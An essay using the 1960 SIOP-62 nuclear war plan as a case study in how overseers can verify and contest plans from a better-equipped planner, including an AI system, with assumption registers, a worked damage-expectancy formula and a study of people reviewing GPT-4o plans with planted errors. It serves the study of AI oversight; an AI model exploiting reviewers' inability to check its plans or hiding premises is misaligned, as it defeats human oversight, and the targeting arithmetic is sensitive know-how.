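# How to contest a plan made by a more capable computational planner: lessons from early computerized nuclear war planning

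## The problem, and the war plan that serves as the test case

Many organizations separate planning from approval. A planner works out what to do, such as which roads to repair, how many hospital beds to keep open or which targets to bomb. An overseer, who may be a person or a body, then has the duty to approve, change or reject the plan. This works well enough when the overseer could have done the planner's job given another week, but badly when the planner has data, staff and machines that the overseer lacks. The planner then claims that the plan is optimal, meaning the best possible use of the available means, and nobody outside the planning staff can recompute it to check. A military staff with computers put the American government in this position in 1960. An AI system that writes strategic plans could put its overseers in the same position.

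An overseer who is unwilling to simply sign the plan can try to reproduce it, verify it or contest it. People often confuse these three tasks, which require very different resources.

Reproducing a plan means rerunning the whole calculation with the same inputs and method to see whether it gives the same answer. This takes nearly the same resources as the planner has, which the overseer lacks. Reproduction catches arithmetic errors but not faulty premises, because a faithful rerun uses the same premises as the original.

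Verifying a plan means checking that it follows its own rules. This takes far less work, because the overseer can test the rules one at a time on a sample. The planners wrote such rules down in September 1960, and Blouin and Ingelido circulated them to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, in *Note From the Secretaries to the JCS*. One rule limited each target to the number of weapons required for the desired level of destruction. Another called for enough time or distance between neighboring explosions to protect aircraft still on their way in. A reviewer with the strike schedule and the staff's figures could have picked twenty targets and checked both rules.

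To contest a plan is to challenge it on stated grounds that the planner must answer, without having to produce a better plan. A contest questions the assumptions behind the planning rules, such as who chose the desired level of destruction and whether a lower level would be enough. A plan can pass every verification without these questions being answered. In *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower*, President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, reported after an inspection in November 1960 that the planners were following their directives but that the directives needed review.

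### Where an assumption can hide

The overseer hopes to find hidden assumptions, which are premises that the plan as presented does not state and that would change the plan if they were different. Many unstated premises would make no difference to the plan, and an overseer with limited time should ignore them.

A plan's objective is one place where a choice can be hidden. A navigation app set to find the fastest route will send a nervous learner onto a motorway to save two minutes. The route is the fastest, but the driver might gladly have driven ten minutes longer on quiet roads. The screen shows only a line and an arrival time, with no sign that anyone chose speed over ease.

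Assumptions are also hidden in the planning factors, the numbers used in the calculation, because many of them are estimates. A caterer who expects 15 percent of 200 invited guests to stay away will order 170 meals, but one who expects 5 percent to stay away will order 190. A host who sees only the invoice has no reason to ask about absent guests, even though that estimate can change the order by 20 meals.

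The hardest premises to notice concern effects that the calculation leaves out. A town council may schedule roadworks for weekday mornings because the contractor charges least then. The hours that drivers lose in the queue cost the council nothing, so they don't appear in the comparison of bids. Every figure in the file is correct, so an overseer who checks them all will find no error and has to think of the delays unprompted.

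### The test case and its limit

The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, was the American plan for general nuclear war. A military staff in Omaha, Nebraska, wrote the first version in the late summer and autumn of 1960 and called it SIOP-62 because it was for fiscal year 1962. Admirals, scientists and cabinet officers objected to it from the start, and many of their objections, with the planners' replies, are now public. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Posture During the Cold War* (2020) recounts how the dispute continued through the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. Presidents tried to guide the targeting, but the staff that prepared the plan escaped serious civilian scrutiny until near the end of that period.

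The comparison with an AI planner is limited because the planner of 1960 was an organization with computers. It drew most of its people and methods from the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command that held most American nuclear bombers and missiles. SAC was well ahead of its critics in data, staff and calculation. In WGBH's *Rivalry Between Military Branches over Nuclear Targeting*, a 1986 interview, a Navy officer who served on the first planning staff conceded that SAC computed probabilities and went about targeting far more professionally than the other services, and that it was the first to process the photographs from spy planes.

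SAC had no such lead in judgement. The same officer blamed it for a bomber threat that never materialized and for the "missile gap" of the 1960 election, which the next Secretary of Defense found did not exist. The officers who reviewed the plan had careers much like those of the men who wrote it, and they could follow any step once someone showed it to them. The case is therefore relevant to planners who know more than their reviewers, but it offers little evidence about a machine that reasons better than its reviewers, who might not understand its premises even after seeing them.

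### Why one plan, and why Omaha

In the 1950s the American commanders who held nuclear weapons each planned their own strikes. By March 1960 Strategic Air Command (SAC) accounted for only about half of the scheduled targets, and commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific accounted for the rest. They often targeted the same places. From 1955 the commanders met once a year to compare plans. According to the Navy officer in the WGBH interview, they checked for weapons due in the same place at the same time but did little about the conflicts they found.

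The Polaris submarine, which could fire nuclear missiles from under water, made the dispute over control of nuclear forces urgent. Walter Poole's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*, the Chiefs' official history, describes a deadlock in which the Air Force wanted a single strategic command over bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, and the Navy opposed it. Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, sided with neither but wanted a single plan. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, he complains that the existing coordination had no referee and that the Navy did not plan to deliver some of its warheads until about fifteen days into a war. SAC had put years of work and "elaborate computers" into targeting, and Gates concluded that no other unit could write an integrated plan.

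Glenn Kent (2008), in *Thinking About America's Defense*, takes much of the credit for the solution. As an Air Force colonel, he advised his superiors to stop asking for command of the submarines and instead ask for a joint planning staff led by SAC's commander, with an admiral as his deputy. Poole points to an earlier proposal by General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who suggested a fairly similar arrangement in August 1959.

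Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, took his objections to the President on August 11, 1960. He accepted a single plan but wanted the Chiefs' own staff in Washington to write it. In Burke's account of the meeting, the State Department's *Draft Memorandum for the Record*, Eisenhower said it made no difference to him who did the work, since the Joint Chiefs would be able to check it. Burke replied that an organization unable to make the plan would have great difficulty checking it, particularly in a hurry. This is the problem an overseer faces, and Burke raised it before anyone had written any of the plan. Eisenhower promised that the Chiefs and the services would have every chance to analyze and correct the result. Gates issued his decision on August 16, and the new body, the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff (JSTPS), began work at SAC headquarters.

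### How guidance reached the planners

Guidance, the written objectives and limits that an overseer gives a planner, reached Omaha in stages. In February 1960 Eisenhower approved a general concept from a secret analysis called Study 2009. The concept called for an "optimum mix" of military and urban-industrial targets, with at least a 75 percent assurance of getting a weapon to each release point. The Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs turned the concept into a targeting policy that August. The director of the JSTPS, acting as the Chiefs' agent, turned the policy into a target list and a plan, and sent both back to the Chiefs to review and approve.

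Gates enclosed a draft of the policy in *Letter From Gates to Goodpaster*, addressed to the President's staff secretary. The objectives were to destroy or neutralize the Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces and the main centers of military and government control, and to destroy enough of the major cities to paralyze the economy. The draft required a 90 percent probability of severe damage to the military and government targets, and the same probability of severe damage to half the industrial floor space in the cities. The director had no authority to command forces, but he would settle disagreements among the commanders himself so that the work could finish on time, and point them out when he presented the plan.

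The policy still left out a good deal. In the version that Kennedy's briefers later described, the objective for cities was the general level of destruction "as indicated in Study No. 2009". Gates's draft orders gave even the director only selected portions of that study, on a strict need-to-know basis. The policy also set a minimum of 75 percent for delivery but let the planners go higher. William Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, reports that the finished plan averaged 85 percent, which raised the number of weapons it called for. The policy did not define the method either, and the Navy officer recalled that one of the staff's first jobs was to decide how to interpret the guidance. He remembered the destruction of cities as the first priority, whereas Gates's draft lists the enemy's nuclear forces first.

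General Thomas Power presided over that interpretation. He commanded SAC from 1957 to 1964 and directed the JSTPS from 1960 to 1964, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). As director he drew up the plan that implied how many weapons the country needed, while also leading the command that supplied most of them. SAC provided 2,878 of the 3,419 weapons in the following plan, according to the Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964). The staff grew from 269 people in September 1960 to 302 in January 1961. Burke, in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*, complained that Air Force officers held every key position except the deputy's, and that almost all of them also kept a job at SAC. This doesn't prove that anyone distorted the figures, but the planner had an interest in some of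 the answers, which is a good reason to ask about the plan's premises.

### The size of SIOP-62

*The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan* (1961), the text of a Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing for President Kennedy, presented the plan as the "optimum employment" of American nuclear forces. The planners had started from more than 80,000 potential targets and cut them to 3,729 installations that they considered essential to attack. Many of these were close enough together for one explosion to destroy several, so 1,060 aim points, which the planners called desired ground zeros (DGZs), covered them all.

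With enough warning to prepare the full force, the United States would have sent over 3,200 weapons against those 1,060 targets. The alert force, which could launch within minutes of a surprise attack, would have sent 1,706 weapons against 725 targets. These figures come from the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves"* (2004). Other sources differ slightly. The Kennedy briefing gives 3,267 weapons for the full force and 1,685 for the alert force, and Burr finds 1,043 aim points in SAC's own history, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. The staff kept amending the plan after its approval, which probably explains much of the difference.

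From these totals alone, an overseer could ask why the plan used roughly three weapons for every aim point. It did so partly because the guidance demanded high probabilities of severe damage, and partly because of the planning factors. SAC's history lists the factors for the next plan, including each weapon's reliability and accuracy, its chances of surviving on the ground and of getting past the defenses, and an allowance for darkness and bad weather. Each factor lowers the chance that a single weapon will do the required damage, so the planners assigned more weapons. The Navy officer advised anyone who thought the result excessive to get the guidance changed.

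That advice covers the objective, but it can miss an effect left out of the calculation. The Army, the Navy and the Atlantic and Pacific commands all raised an objection that did not require SAC's computers: the planners' measure of damage should include fire and radiation as well as blast. They argued that the plan would then have needed less force against its targets.

The overseers had very little time to raise such points. Gates, the Joint Chiefs and the senior commanders met in Omaha on December 1 and 2, 1960, and approved the plan. Kent, writing nearly fifty years later, dates the meeting to December 18, but Burke's memorandum was written that month and the Kennedy briefing also gives December 2. Kent's account of the tactics is more useful. He recalls advising Power to define the plan as only an allocation of weapons to aim points, so that arguments about weather, air defenses or the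 hardness of targets would concern the plan's likely effects and could not count as objections to the plan itself. By his account, Power invited the Army and Navy to propose changes to the allocation, accepted all of them, and told Gates that the allocation was no longer in dispute, and Gates pressed for approval.

Burke thought approval was justified because naval officers had worked on the plan in Omaha and the next version could correct its faults. He also recorded that those present had approved the plan based on Power's presentation, without studying the plan itself. The target list was not available at the meeting and would not be for several days.

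## Finding where judgement enters the calculation

A reviewer who cannot rerun a calculation can still follow it from start to finish and mark every point where someone made a choice. Sometimes a person makes the choice directly, as when an officer decides that one airfield matters more than another. Often a person wrote a rule months earlier, and a computer applies it to thousands of cases. A different rule might have produced a different plan, even though the rule seems more objective than a direct choice because it treats every case alike.

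To find where judgement enters the calculation, a reviewer needs only a description of the steps. Strategic Air Command's history of SIOP-63, the second version of the war plan, contains a good one. The staff prepared that plan in about eight months, from the arrival of new guidance in October 1961 to the Joint Chiefs' approval in June 1962. The new guidance called for more options, but the Atlantic and Pacific commands' representatives in Omaha had already complained that the methods were practically the same as the first plan's.

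### From 12,000 installations to a timetable

The planners started with an inventory of about 12,000 installations in the Soviet bloc and China. They used criteria from the targeting policy to select the strategically significant ones, which they stored on computer tape. The definition of "strategic" is the first judgement for a challenger to identify, because a broader definition lengthens the target list, and a longer list calls for more weapons.

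The staff then weighed the installations against one another to give each a relative worth. According to Burke's description of the first plan, SAC already had one points system for military installations and control centers and another for urban and industrial targets. The guidance called for a mix, so the planners had to rank airfields against steelworks, but the two kinds of points were not mathematically compatible. The planners merged them into a new kind, called OMEGA points, which Burke considered an arbitrary judgement. Burke was unsympathetic to SAC, but he was right about the difficulty. Somebody has to decide how many steelworks are worth one airfield, because no computer can work it out, and after that the points look like any other data.

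Next, a computer grouped neighboring installations into "target islands" and found the smallest number of aim points, or DGZs, that would meet the damage criteria. Computers are good at this kind of search, so the reviewer should mark the criteria, not the search, as a place where judgement enters. The planners then tentatively assigned a weapon to each aim point and checked its effects against limits on fallout in friendly countries and, for some attack options, on harm to cities.

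Assigning the bombers and missiles took more work by hand. A planner chose a sortie, meaning one flight by one aircraft or missile, and took an aim point from a priority list. He studied the enemy defenses, sketched a route and applied the planning factors for what might go wrong. If the sortie then had a low probability of reaching the target, he looked for improvements, and if none helped he tried another sortie. A reviewer would want to know what probability counted as low. The order in which planners assigned forces was also a choice. They assigned SAC's forces and the Polaris submarines first, and the Pacific commander objected to his own forces having to wait.

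Finally, the commands wrote detailed flight plans, and a computer checked for weapons due over neighboring targets at conflicting times. The staff then printed a timing sheet for each sortie. Burr suggests that the first SIOP was essentially a stack of these sheets. If so, an overseer who received the finished plan would have seen routes and arrival times, but not the choices behind them.

Some choices came before any of these steps. On September 14, 1960, at its first meeting, the staff's policy committee approved the ground rules that Blouin and Ingelido later circulated. Besides the limit on weapons per target, the rules required planners to apply all available alert forces to the target system. The two requirements are compatible if spare weapons go to additional targets, but together they left no alert forces in reserve. In December, Burke asked whether the plan needed all its forces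 and whether some should wait until after the initial attack. A reviewer who began with the computer's inputs would have missed that question, because the committee had settled it before the inputs existed.

### Kistiakowsky's inspection

Kistiakowsky's inspection for Eisenhower was a walk-through of this kind, while the planning staff was still writing the first plan. The idea apparently came from the Navy. George Rathjens, a member of Kistiakowsky's staff, recalls in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens, 1986* (1986) that Burke helped arrange the visit because the Navy feared the Air Force would use the plan against it. Rathjens warned that he could no longer separate what he knew then from what he had read since.

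Rathjens first spent a couple of days in Omaha looking at the operation. He then returned with Kistiakowsky and Herbert Scoville, a senior CIA official, and the planning staff briefed them from November 3 to 5, 1960. They based their written comments on those briefings, not on an audit of the computer programs.

The briefers stressed that the procedure was objective and that machines did much of it, but Kistiakowsky found so many consecutive steps of judgement that the points system, and the machine calculations that used it, appeared to be "of very secondary importance". In two very important parts of the plan, the staff computed an answer by machine and then redid the work by judgement, which in effect wasted the computed answer. Censors have removed the passages that identify these parts. Kistiakowsky also called the procedure for assigning weapons complex and its logic not wholly clear,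 and he thought some uses of the machines might be unsound.

A reviewer can reach the finding about the two parts without a computer, just by asking at each step what happens next to the machine's output.

Kistiakowsky also traced the planners' rules for choosing targets and assessing damage to Study 2009, a high-level study that had followed SAC's earlier war plans rather closely. Because the study and the planning staff had both drawn on those plans, an overseer could not treat their agreement as independent support for the rules.

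He did not think these faults were urgent. The full alert force had so many weapons that even a clumsy assignment would cause enormous damage. He worried more about later plans for a smaller force, the part that might survive a surprise attack. If the staff assigned those weapons inefficiently, they would appear to achieve too little in the calculation, and someone could present that as "evidence" that the country needed more. He recommended putting the plan into effect and starting a review, with help from more expert programmers such as those in the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group.

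Rathjens remembered another judgement that the computers would not have revealed. The staff in Omaha treated the guidance's 90 percent as a minimum and aimed for 97 percent on many targets, so an overseer who compared the plan with the guidance would have found that it complied.

Power replied that the report's conclusions reflected "a lack of complete familiarization" with the staff's procedures. This was partly fair, since nobody masters such a process in a few days of briefings. But the Atlantic Command's representative on the staff, who saw the procedures from the inside, essentially agreed with the report. He wasn't neutral either, because his command supplied Polaris submarines and carrier aircraft and had its own quarrel with SAC's methods, but his agreement makes it hard to attribute the criticism to ignorance. An overseer who gets Power's answer can ask which step the reviewers misunderstood.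 Here the planners could have shown, for one of the two disputed parts, where the machine's figures remained in the final plan.

### The disputed planning factors

The staff preparing SIOP-63 argued at length about its planning factors. Working committees proposed figures, a policy committee with members from the services and commands debated them, and Power decided whatever the members could not settle. Strategic Air Command's historian listed the disagreements in an appendix, which is a useful example of a list of assumptions. The table gives five of the disagreements. Planners measured bombing accuracy as the radius of the circle in which half the bombs would fall.

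| Planning factor | SAC's representative | Other positions | Power's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warheads that are duds | 5 percent | 2.7 percent | 2.7 percent |
| Bombs that are duds | 5 percent | 2 percent | 5 percent, as in SIOP-62 |
| Accuracy of certain all-weather aircraft | 3,000 feet at best when bombing by radar | As little as 600 feet | Each command's own figure |
| Losses to unknown defenses | 1 percent per 100 nautical miles, as in SIOP-62 | No allowance | 1 percent per 200 nautical miles, up to 10 percent |
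| "Clobber factor", for low-flying aircraft lost to unknown hazards | 1 percent per 100 nautical miles, as in SIOP-62 | No allowance | No allowance |

SAC's representative took the most pessimistic view every time, and the Air Force's representative sometimes agreed with him. Power also commanded SAC, but he didn't always rule in its favor. He fully accepted its figure only for bombs, reasoning that crews might mishandle them. The appendix also shows that some of the figures had little basis. Nobody can measure losses to unknown defenses, and Power set the rate for them at half the old one, which looks more like a compromise than an estimate. His ruling on accuracy let each command rate its own aircraft.

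The longest argument concerned weather and darkness. Some aircraft could bomb only if the crew could see the target. For these, the staff averaged the chance of success in daylight and good weather with the chance at night in bad weather. If the chances were 80 percent and zero, the plan would use 40 percent, which is wrong for both conditions. The Atlantic Command had formally dissented from this factor when the staff presented the first plan to the Secretary of Defense. In 1961, with the Pacific Command's support, it again asked the staff to drop the factor.

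Power conceded that the weather factor involved judgements that nobody could prove either way. But he thought that dropping it would only improve the "bookkeeping", and that it was better to err toward pessimism about American capability and plan accordingly. He put off the decision until the Joint Chiefs' guidance arrived. It required a weather factor, and in December he kept the old method.

Planners have a serious reason to be pessimistic about how well weapons will work. If weapons fail more often than expected, targets that could fire back will survive, and no one will find out until the war has begun. But guarding against this danger can increase another, because low estimates of success add weapons to the plan, and more weapons can mean more fallout. When the staff calculated fallout for the first plan, it assumed that only one weapon would go off at each aim point, although the plan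 had about three weapons for each. It also left out the fallout from enemy weapons. So if American weapons had worked better than the pessimists feared, people in neighboring countries could have received far more radiation than the staff had calculated. When a planner describes an assumption as conservative, the overseer should ask which danger it guards against and whether the rest of the plan uses the same assumption.

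SAC's representative was not always pessimistic either. He opposed any allowance for bombers and missiles that an enemy attack would destroy before launch. Power understood that the Joint Chiefs wanted one, so he overruled the representative. The Pacific commander then objected to the staff applying the allowance while assigning weapons, which leads planners to assign more. He wanted it applied afterwards, in the damage estimate, where it only lowers the forecast, but the staff kept to its method.

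### An assumption register

The appendix records who wanted what, but its published entries do not show how much of the plan depended on each dispute. A reviewer can keep a fuller list, called an assumption register, with one line for every choice found in the walk-through. Each line records the assumption's source, owner, alternatives and effect on the plan.

The source is what the figure is based on, such as a test, an intelligence estimate, an earlier plan or somebody's experience. Marshall (2011), in *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution*, describes how American military doctrine separates facts, which are known to be true, from assumptions, which are suppositions. This distinction can be hard to apply. On another visit to Omaha, Rathjens and his colleagues looked at photographs in which Power pointed out future Soviet missile sites. They could see only railway spurs and roads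 in remote areas. When they asked how he knew, it emerged that he simply believed it. In a register, the source for those missile sites would be General Power's opinion.

An assumption's owner is the person who can change it. By the end of 1961 the weather factor had two owners, because the Joint Chiefs required a factor and Power chose how to calculate it. A critic who complained to only one of them could expect to be told that the other was responsible.

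The reviewer should look first for alternative figures that a competent person has already defended, and the best place to find them is in dissents inside the planning staff. In the dispute over unknown defenses, for example, SAC's rule would count 10 percent of the aircraft as lost on a route with 1,000 nautical miles of such defenses, Power's rule 5 percent and the Atlantic Command's none.

The effect on the plan is the only entry the overseer usually can't fill in alone, but the overseer can ask the planner to substitute the alternative figure and report what changes. In 1962 a plan took eight months, so a full rerun wasn't feasible. But the staff could have reworked twenty targets with and without the disputed factor to see whether it made enough difference to argue about.

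### Which assumptions hold the plan up

A full register of the war plan might have run to hundreds of lines, so an overseer with little time needs a way to choose among them. RAND, an American research institute, developed one, called assumption-based planning, while helping the Army with long-range planning. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) calls an assumption important if negating it would significantly change the plan. The reviewer supposes the assumption is false and asks what the planners would then do differently.

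One Army concept assumed that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces. The Army had spent a great deal to prepare for this, but the assumption failed the test because the concept would have stayed the same if the Army had fought alone. The concept also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective, and it had serious problems without that assumption.

In his 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar renames the important assumptions "load-bearing". He argues that planners should worry most about load-bearing assumptions that are also vulnerable, meaning that future events could plausibly overturn them. His example is a dinner for two. The plan depends on the other person being free, which is a fairly safe assumption for a spouse's birthday but a shaky one for a first date. The planner may also be assuming, without noticing, that the guest likes seafood.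 For each vulnerable load-bearing assumption, planners choose a warning sign to watch for, look for ways to keep the assumption true, and prepare for its failure.

The war plan probably depended on the assumption of adequate warning. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's interview, Rathjens recalls that SAC expected enough warning to carry out its plan without much interruption, and that one plan served both for striking first and for striking back. The planners hedged by aiming different types of weapon at the same target. But if the warning had failed and much of the force had been lost on the ground, the surviving forces would have hit whichever targets they had been assigned, which nobody had chosen as a set.

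Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in the Army concept, 15 explicit and eight implicit. They print nine as examples and remark that, in retrospect, only the implicit ones among these were arguably important. Nine examples from one document are weak evidence, but they suggest that a planner's own list may consist largely of unimportant assumptions. To find the important ones, the RAND team looked for statements that reflect a real choice. "We will stress offensive operations" reflects one, because an army could sensibly do the opposite, and the reader can ask what about the world makes offense the better option. A promise to produce the best soldiers reflects no such choice, since no army would plan to produce the worst. Dewar also recommends showing outsiders the list and telling them it contains every assumption the planners could think of, because newcomers tend to add something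 that seems obvious to them but that the planners missed.

Before using the method, an overseer would need to extend it to cover objectives, such as 90 percent destruction, which the overseer may be able to change with a memorandum. The method leaves these out because RAND defines an assumption as an assertion about the future, and the Army study concentrated on matters outside the Army's control. The evidence for the method is thin. Its developers judged it mainly by whether planners found it useful, and Dewar admits that it is difficult to count the surprises it has prevented.

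### Quizzing reviewers about an AI system's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of the idea on people reviewing an AI system's plans. They recruited 214 participants online and gave each five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews or summarizing a news article. Each task came with a plan of four to six steps and a draft that followed it, both prepared in advance with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error. One had a wrong step, another lacked a necessary step and a third included irrelevant steps.

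Participants rated how ready the work was, did their group's exercise, then rated the work again and wrote comments. The 45 people in the assumption group picked at least one step of the plan and said what the AI system must have assumed in choosing it, either from a short list or in their own words. The 50 people in the what-if group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. Another 59 did both exercises, and a control group of 60 only clicked a button to proceed.

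The assumption group accepted faulty work least often and the what-if group most often. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but the difference between the assumption and control groups was not. The quiz did not make the tasks significantly more taxing.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order of the raw results. It estimates accuracy at 33 percent for the assumption group, 42 percent for those who did both exercises, 52 percent for the control group and 58 percent for the what-if group. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe it as consistent with the raw results. Participants also did worse on the faulty plans in the raw data but better on them in the adjusted model. The model may have counted wrong answers as right ones, which would explain both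 reversals, but the paper doesn't mention such an error. As it stands, the experiment does not show that an assumption quiz works better than ordinary reading.

Interviews with 12 other participants give a better idea of how the quiz might help. One had skimmed a draft and did not know where to start checking it. After reading the question about assumptions, this person went back to a step where the AI system had apparently assumed access to information that was not in the task materials. Another participant noticed that a plan subtly favored one stakeholder's point of view, which the task had not called for.

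GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the quiz options, so any premise it overlooked was probably missing from the options too. Reviewers should avoid this weakness by filling in the register from their own reading before they ask the planner for its list of assumptions. If they find an assumption that the plan depends on and the planner left out, that is a good place to start the questions.

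## Recalculating a requirement and testing it on known cases

Only the planner can work out how an assumption affects the whole plan, but an overseer can work out how it affects a single line. SIOP-62 consisted largely of decisions about how many weapons to send to a given aim point, and anyone with the planning factors and a slide rule could have checked one of those decisions in a few minutes.

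### One aim point, worked by hand

The planners measured success by damage expectancy, the probability that a target suffers a stated level of damage. The Navy officer in the WGBH interview explained the calculation on a sheet of paper. He was Gerry Miller, later a vice admiral, and the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Gerry Miller* (1986) is a transcript of the same conversation with the questions included. The formula has two parts:

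damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage on arrival

The probability of arrival is itself the product of pre-launch survival, reliability and penetration. Pre-launch survival is the chance that the bomber or missile still exists when the order comes. Miller put this at 1.0 for a submerged submarine and very low for an Atlas missile standing in the open during an attack. Reliability is the chance that the weapon launches and flies as it should. He recalled launch figures of 95 percent for some weapons and 30 percent for others. Penetration is the chance of getting past the enemy's defenses. Some bombs also fail to explode. Miller counted this in the second part of the formula and Strategic Air Command counted it under reliability, but the full formula gives the same result either way.

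The formula is still in use. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, found it in a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, SAC's successor. That version adds a factor for the chance of flying into the ground on the way.

If one weapon is not enough, the planners add more. Suppose each weapon has a probability p of doing the damage, and that each succeeds or fails independently of the others. One weapon fails with probability 1 − p, so n weapons all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To reach a required probability D, the planners must bring that down to 1 − D or less. The number of weapons is therefore

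n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

The table shows this calculation for two imaginary planners who must both reach 90 percent. The factors are invented, except that 5 percent and 2 percent were the rival figures for dud bombs in the dispute over SIOP-63.

| Factor | Cautious planner | Confident planner |
|---|---|---|
| Survives until launch | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Launches and flies as planned | 0.80 | 0.90 |
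| Gets past the defenses | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Explodes | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Probability of arrival (product of the above) | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Damages the target on arrival | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Success of one weapon, p | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Weapons needed for D = 0.9 | 4 | 2 |

An officer could defend each figure in the cautious column, but the factors multiply, so slight caution in each one doubles the force. If the cautious planner sends four weapons and the confident planner is right about the factors, the probability of damage is 99 percent, far above what anyone asked for.

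The overseer can also change the factors one at a time to see which are worth arguing about. If the cautious planner adopts the confident figure for either reliability or penetration, the requirement drops from four weapons to three. Adopting the confident figure for survival, duds or damage leaves it at four. The staff's argument about whether 2 or 5 percent of bombs were duds would therefore have made no difference at this aim point, though it would have changed the total across a thousand aim points, because a few would have been close to the threshold.

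The same calculation shows what each weapon contributes. With the cautious factors, one weapon gives 49 percent, two give 74, three give 87 and four give 93. The fourth weapon adds only six points and is needed only because the guidance requires 90 percent. An overseer who knew this might well decide that 87 percent was enough.

Against very hard targets, adding weapons hardly helps. If each weapon has a 5 percent chance of success, the requirement under the formula is 45 weapons. Miller recalled that planners could assign seven weapons to a hardened missile site and still have little chance of doing the required damage. When a requirement is that large, the overseer should go back to the guidance, since the objective may be beyond what the weapons can do.

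The weakest part of the formula is the assumption that weapons fail independently. Weapons that share a base or a design fault can fail together. If there is a 15 percent chance that the target is not where the map shows it, no number of weapons will raise the probability of damage above 85 percent, but a planner who treated that risk as independent for each weapon would keep adding more. Hayes points to a similar risk today, that a communications failure could stop many weapons at once. Strategic Command's instruction requires the services to measure the chance that crews will receive a valid order and act on it in time, but leaves that chance out of the probability of arrival, so the damage expectancy would not reflect such a failure.

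### What higher assurance costs

The arguments over SIOP-62 also involved assurance of delivery, which is easy to confuse with damage expectancy. Assurance of delivery is the probability that a weapon reaches the bomb release line, where the aircraft releases it, and does not include the weapon's effect on the target.

If each weapon has a 0.55 chance of arriving, as in the cautious column, an assurance of 75 percent requires two weapons, 85 percent requires three and 97 percent requires five.

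All three percentages come from the first war plan. The targeting policy set a minimum of 75 percent, and the finished plan averaged 85. In *Army participation in the NSTL/SIOP*, a memorandum for Admiral Burke, Blackburn (1960) complained that the planning staff had gone as high as 97 percent for some 200 aim points. Study 2009, the analysis behind the guidance, had found the forces planned for 1963 adequate at an assurance of 75 to 90 percent, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SIOP 62 Brief* (1961). If each weapon had a 0.55 chance of arriving, reaching 97 percent would have taken five weapons per aim point, compared with two for 75 percent. Over 200 aim points, that is 600 more weapons, nearly a fifth of the full force.

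Some of the gap between the average of 85 percent and the minimum of 75 is unavoidable rather than padding, because planners must send whole weapons. Two weapons that each have a 0.55 chance of success give 80 percent, and two at 0.7 give 91 percent. A staff that never sent more weapons than the minimum required could still have averaged well above 75 percent.

Rounding up to a whole number of weapons is a poor explanation for the 97 percent if the requirement was 75 percent. When one weapon is not enough to reach 75 percent, the smallest sufficient number of identical weapons never gives more than 94 percent. But Rathjens, who visited Omaha with Kistiakowsky, remembered the 97 percent as the staff's reading of a 90 percent requirement. Rounding could produce 97 percent in that case, because one weapon with a 0.83 probability of success falls short of 90 percent and two together give about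 97. An overseer would first have to ask which probability the staff meant and which minimum applied to it.

### Hiroshima and Nagasaki as test cases

Recalculating a line shows how the result depends on the factors, but it cannot show that a damage rule is wrong. The reviewer can test the rule by applying it to a case where the outcome is known. A hospital manager can test a new staffing formula in the same way, by entering last January's admissions and comparing the result with the number of nurses the wards actually needed.

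Nuclear planners had two known cases, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the Navy used Hiroshima to challenge the plan while the staff was still writing it. Blackburn reported on November 1, 1960 that the staff's approach would have required 300 to 500 kilotons at the bomb release line to do the damage that, by his figure, 20 kilotons had done at Hiroshima. (A kiloton is the explosive power of 1,000 tons of TNT.) He was counting only weapons that had reached the release line, so losses on the way should not explain the difference. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) reproduces a report in which Burke made the same point to his admirals without numbers. He said that some facilities at Hiroshima stopped operating and were never repaired, yet this damage would not have met the plan's criteria.

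According to the National Security Archive, the plan's criteria called for three 80-kiloton weapons to destroy a city like Nagasaki, which the United States had bombed with one 22-kiloton weapon. But the planners may have included some of those three weapons in case others failed to arrive, whereas the 1945 bomb did arrive. It is therefore fairer to compare a single 80-kiloton weapon with the 22-kiloton bomb.

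An outsider can also run the formula backwards, from the number of weapons to the chance of success the planners gave each one. If the requirement was 90 percent and the planners assigned three identical weapons, that chance was between 54 and 68 percent. The outsider can then ask which factors made it so low.

The Hiroshima test shows that the staff's rules disagreed with a real event by a factor of 15 to 25 in explosive power. The error may have been smaller than that sounds, because the distance at which a bomb produces a given blast pressure grows only with the cube root of its power. A bomb 15 to 25 times as powerful does the same blast damage about two and a half to three times as far away, so a fairly modest mistake about how far damage reaches could produce a very large mistake about the weapon required.

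The test does not show whether the staff demanded more damage than Hiroshima suffered or underestimated what a bomb does. Miller half-joked about the damage requirement, saying that moderate damage meant gravel, severe damage meant dust, and the guidance called for dust. The distinction matters because an overseer can lower a damage requirement but needs experts to correct a method of predicting damage.

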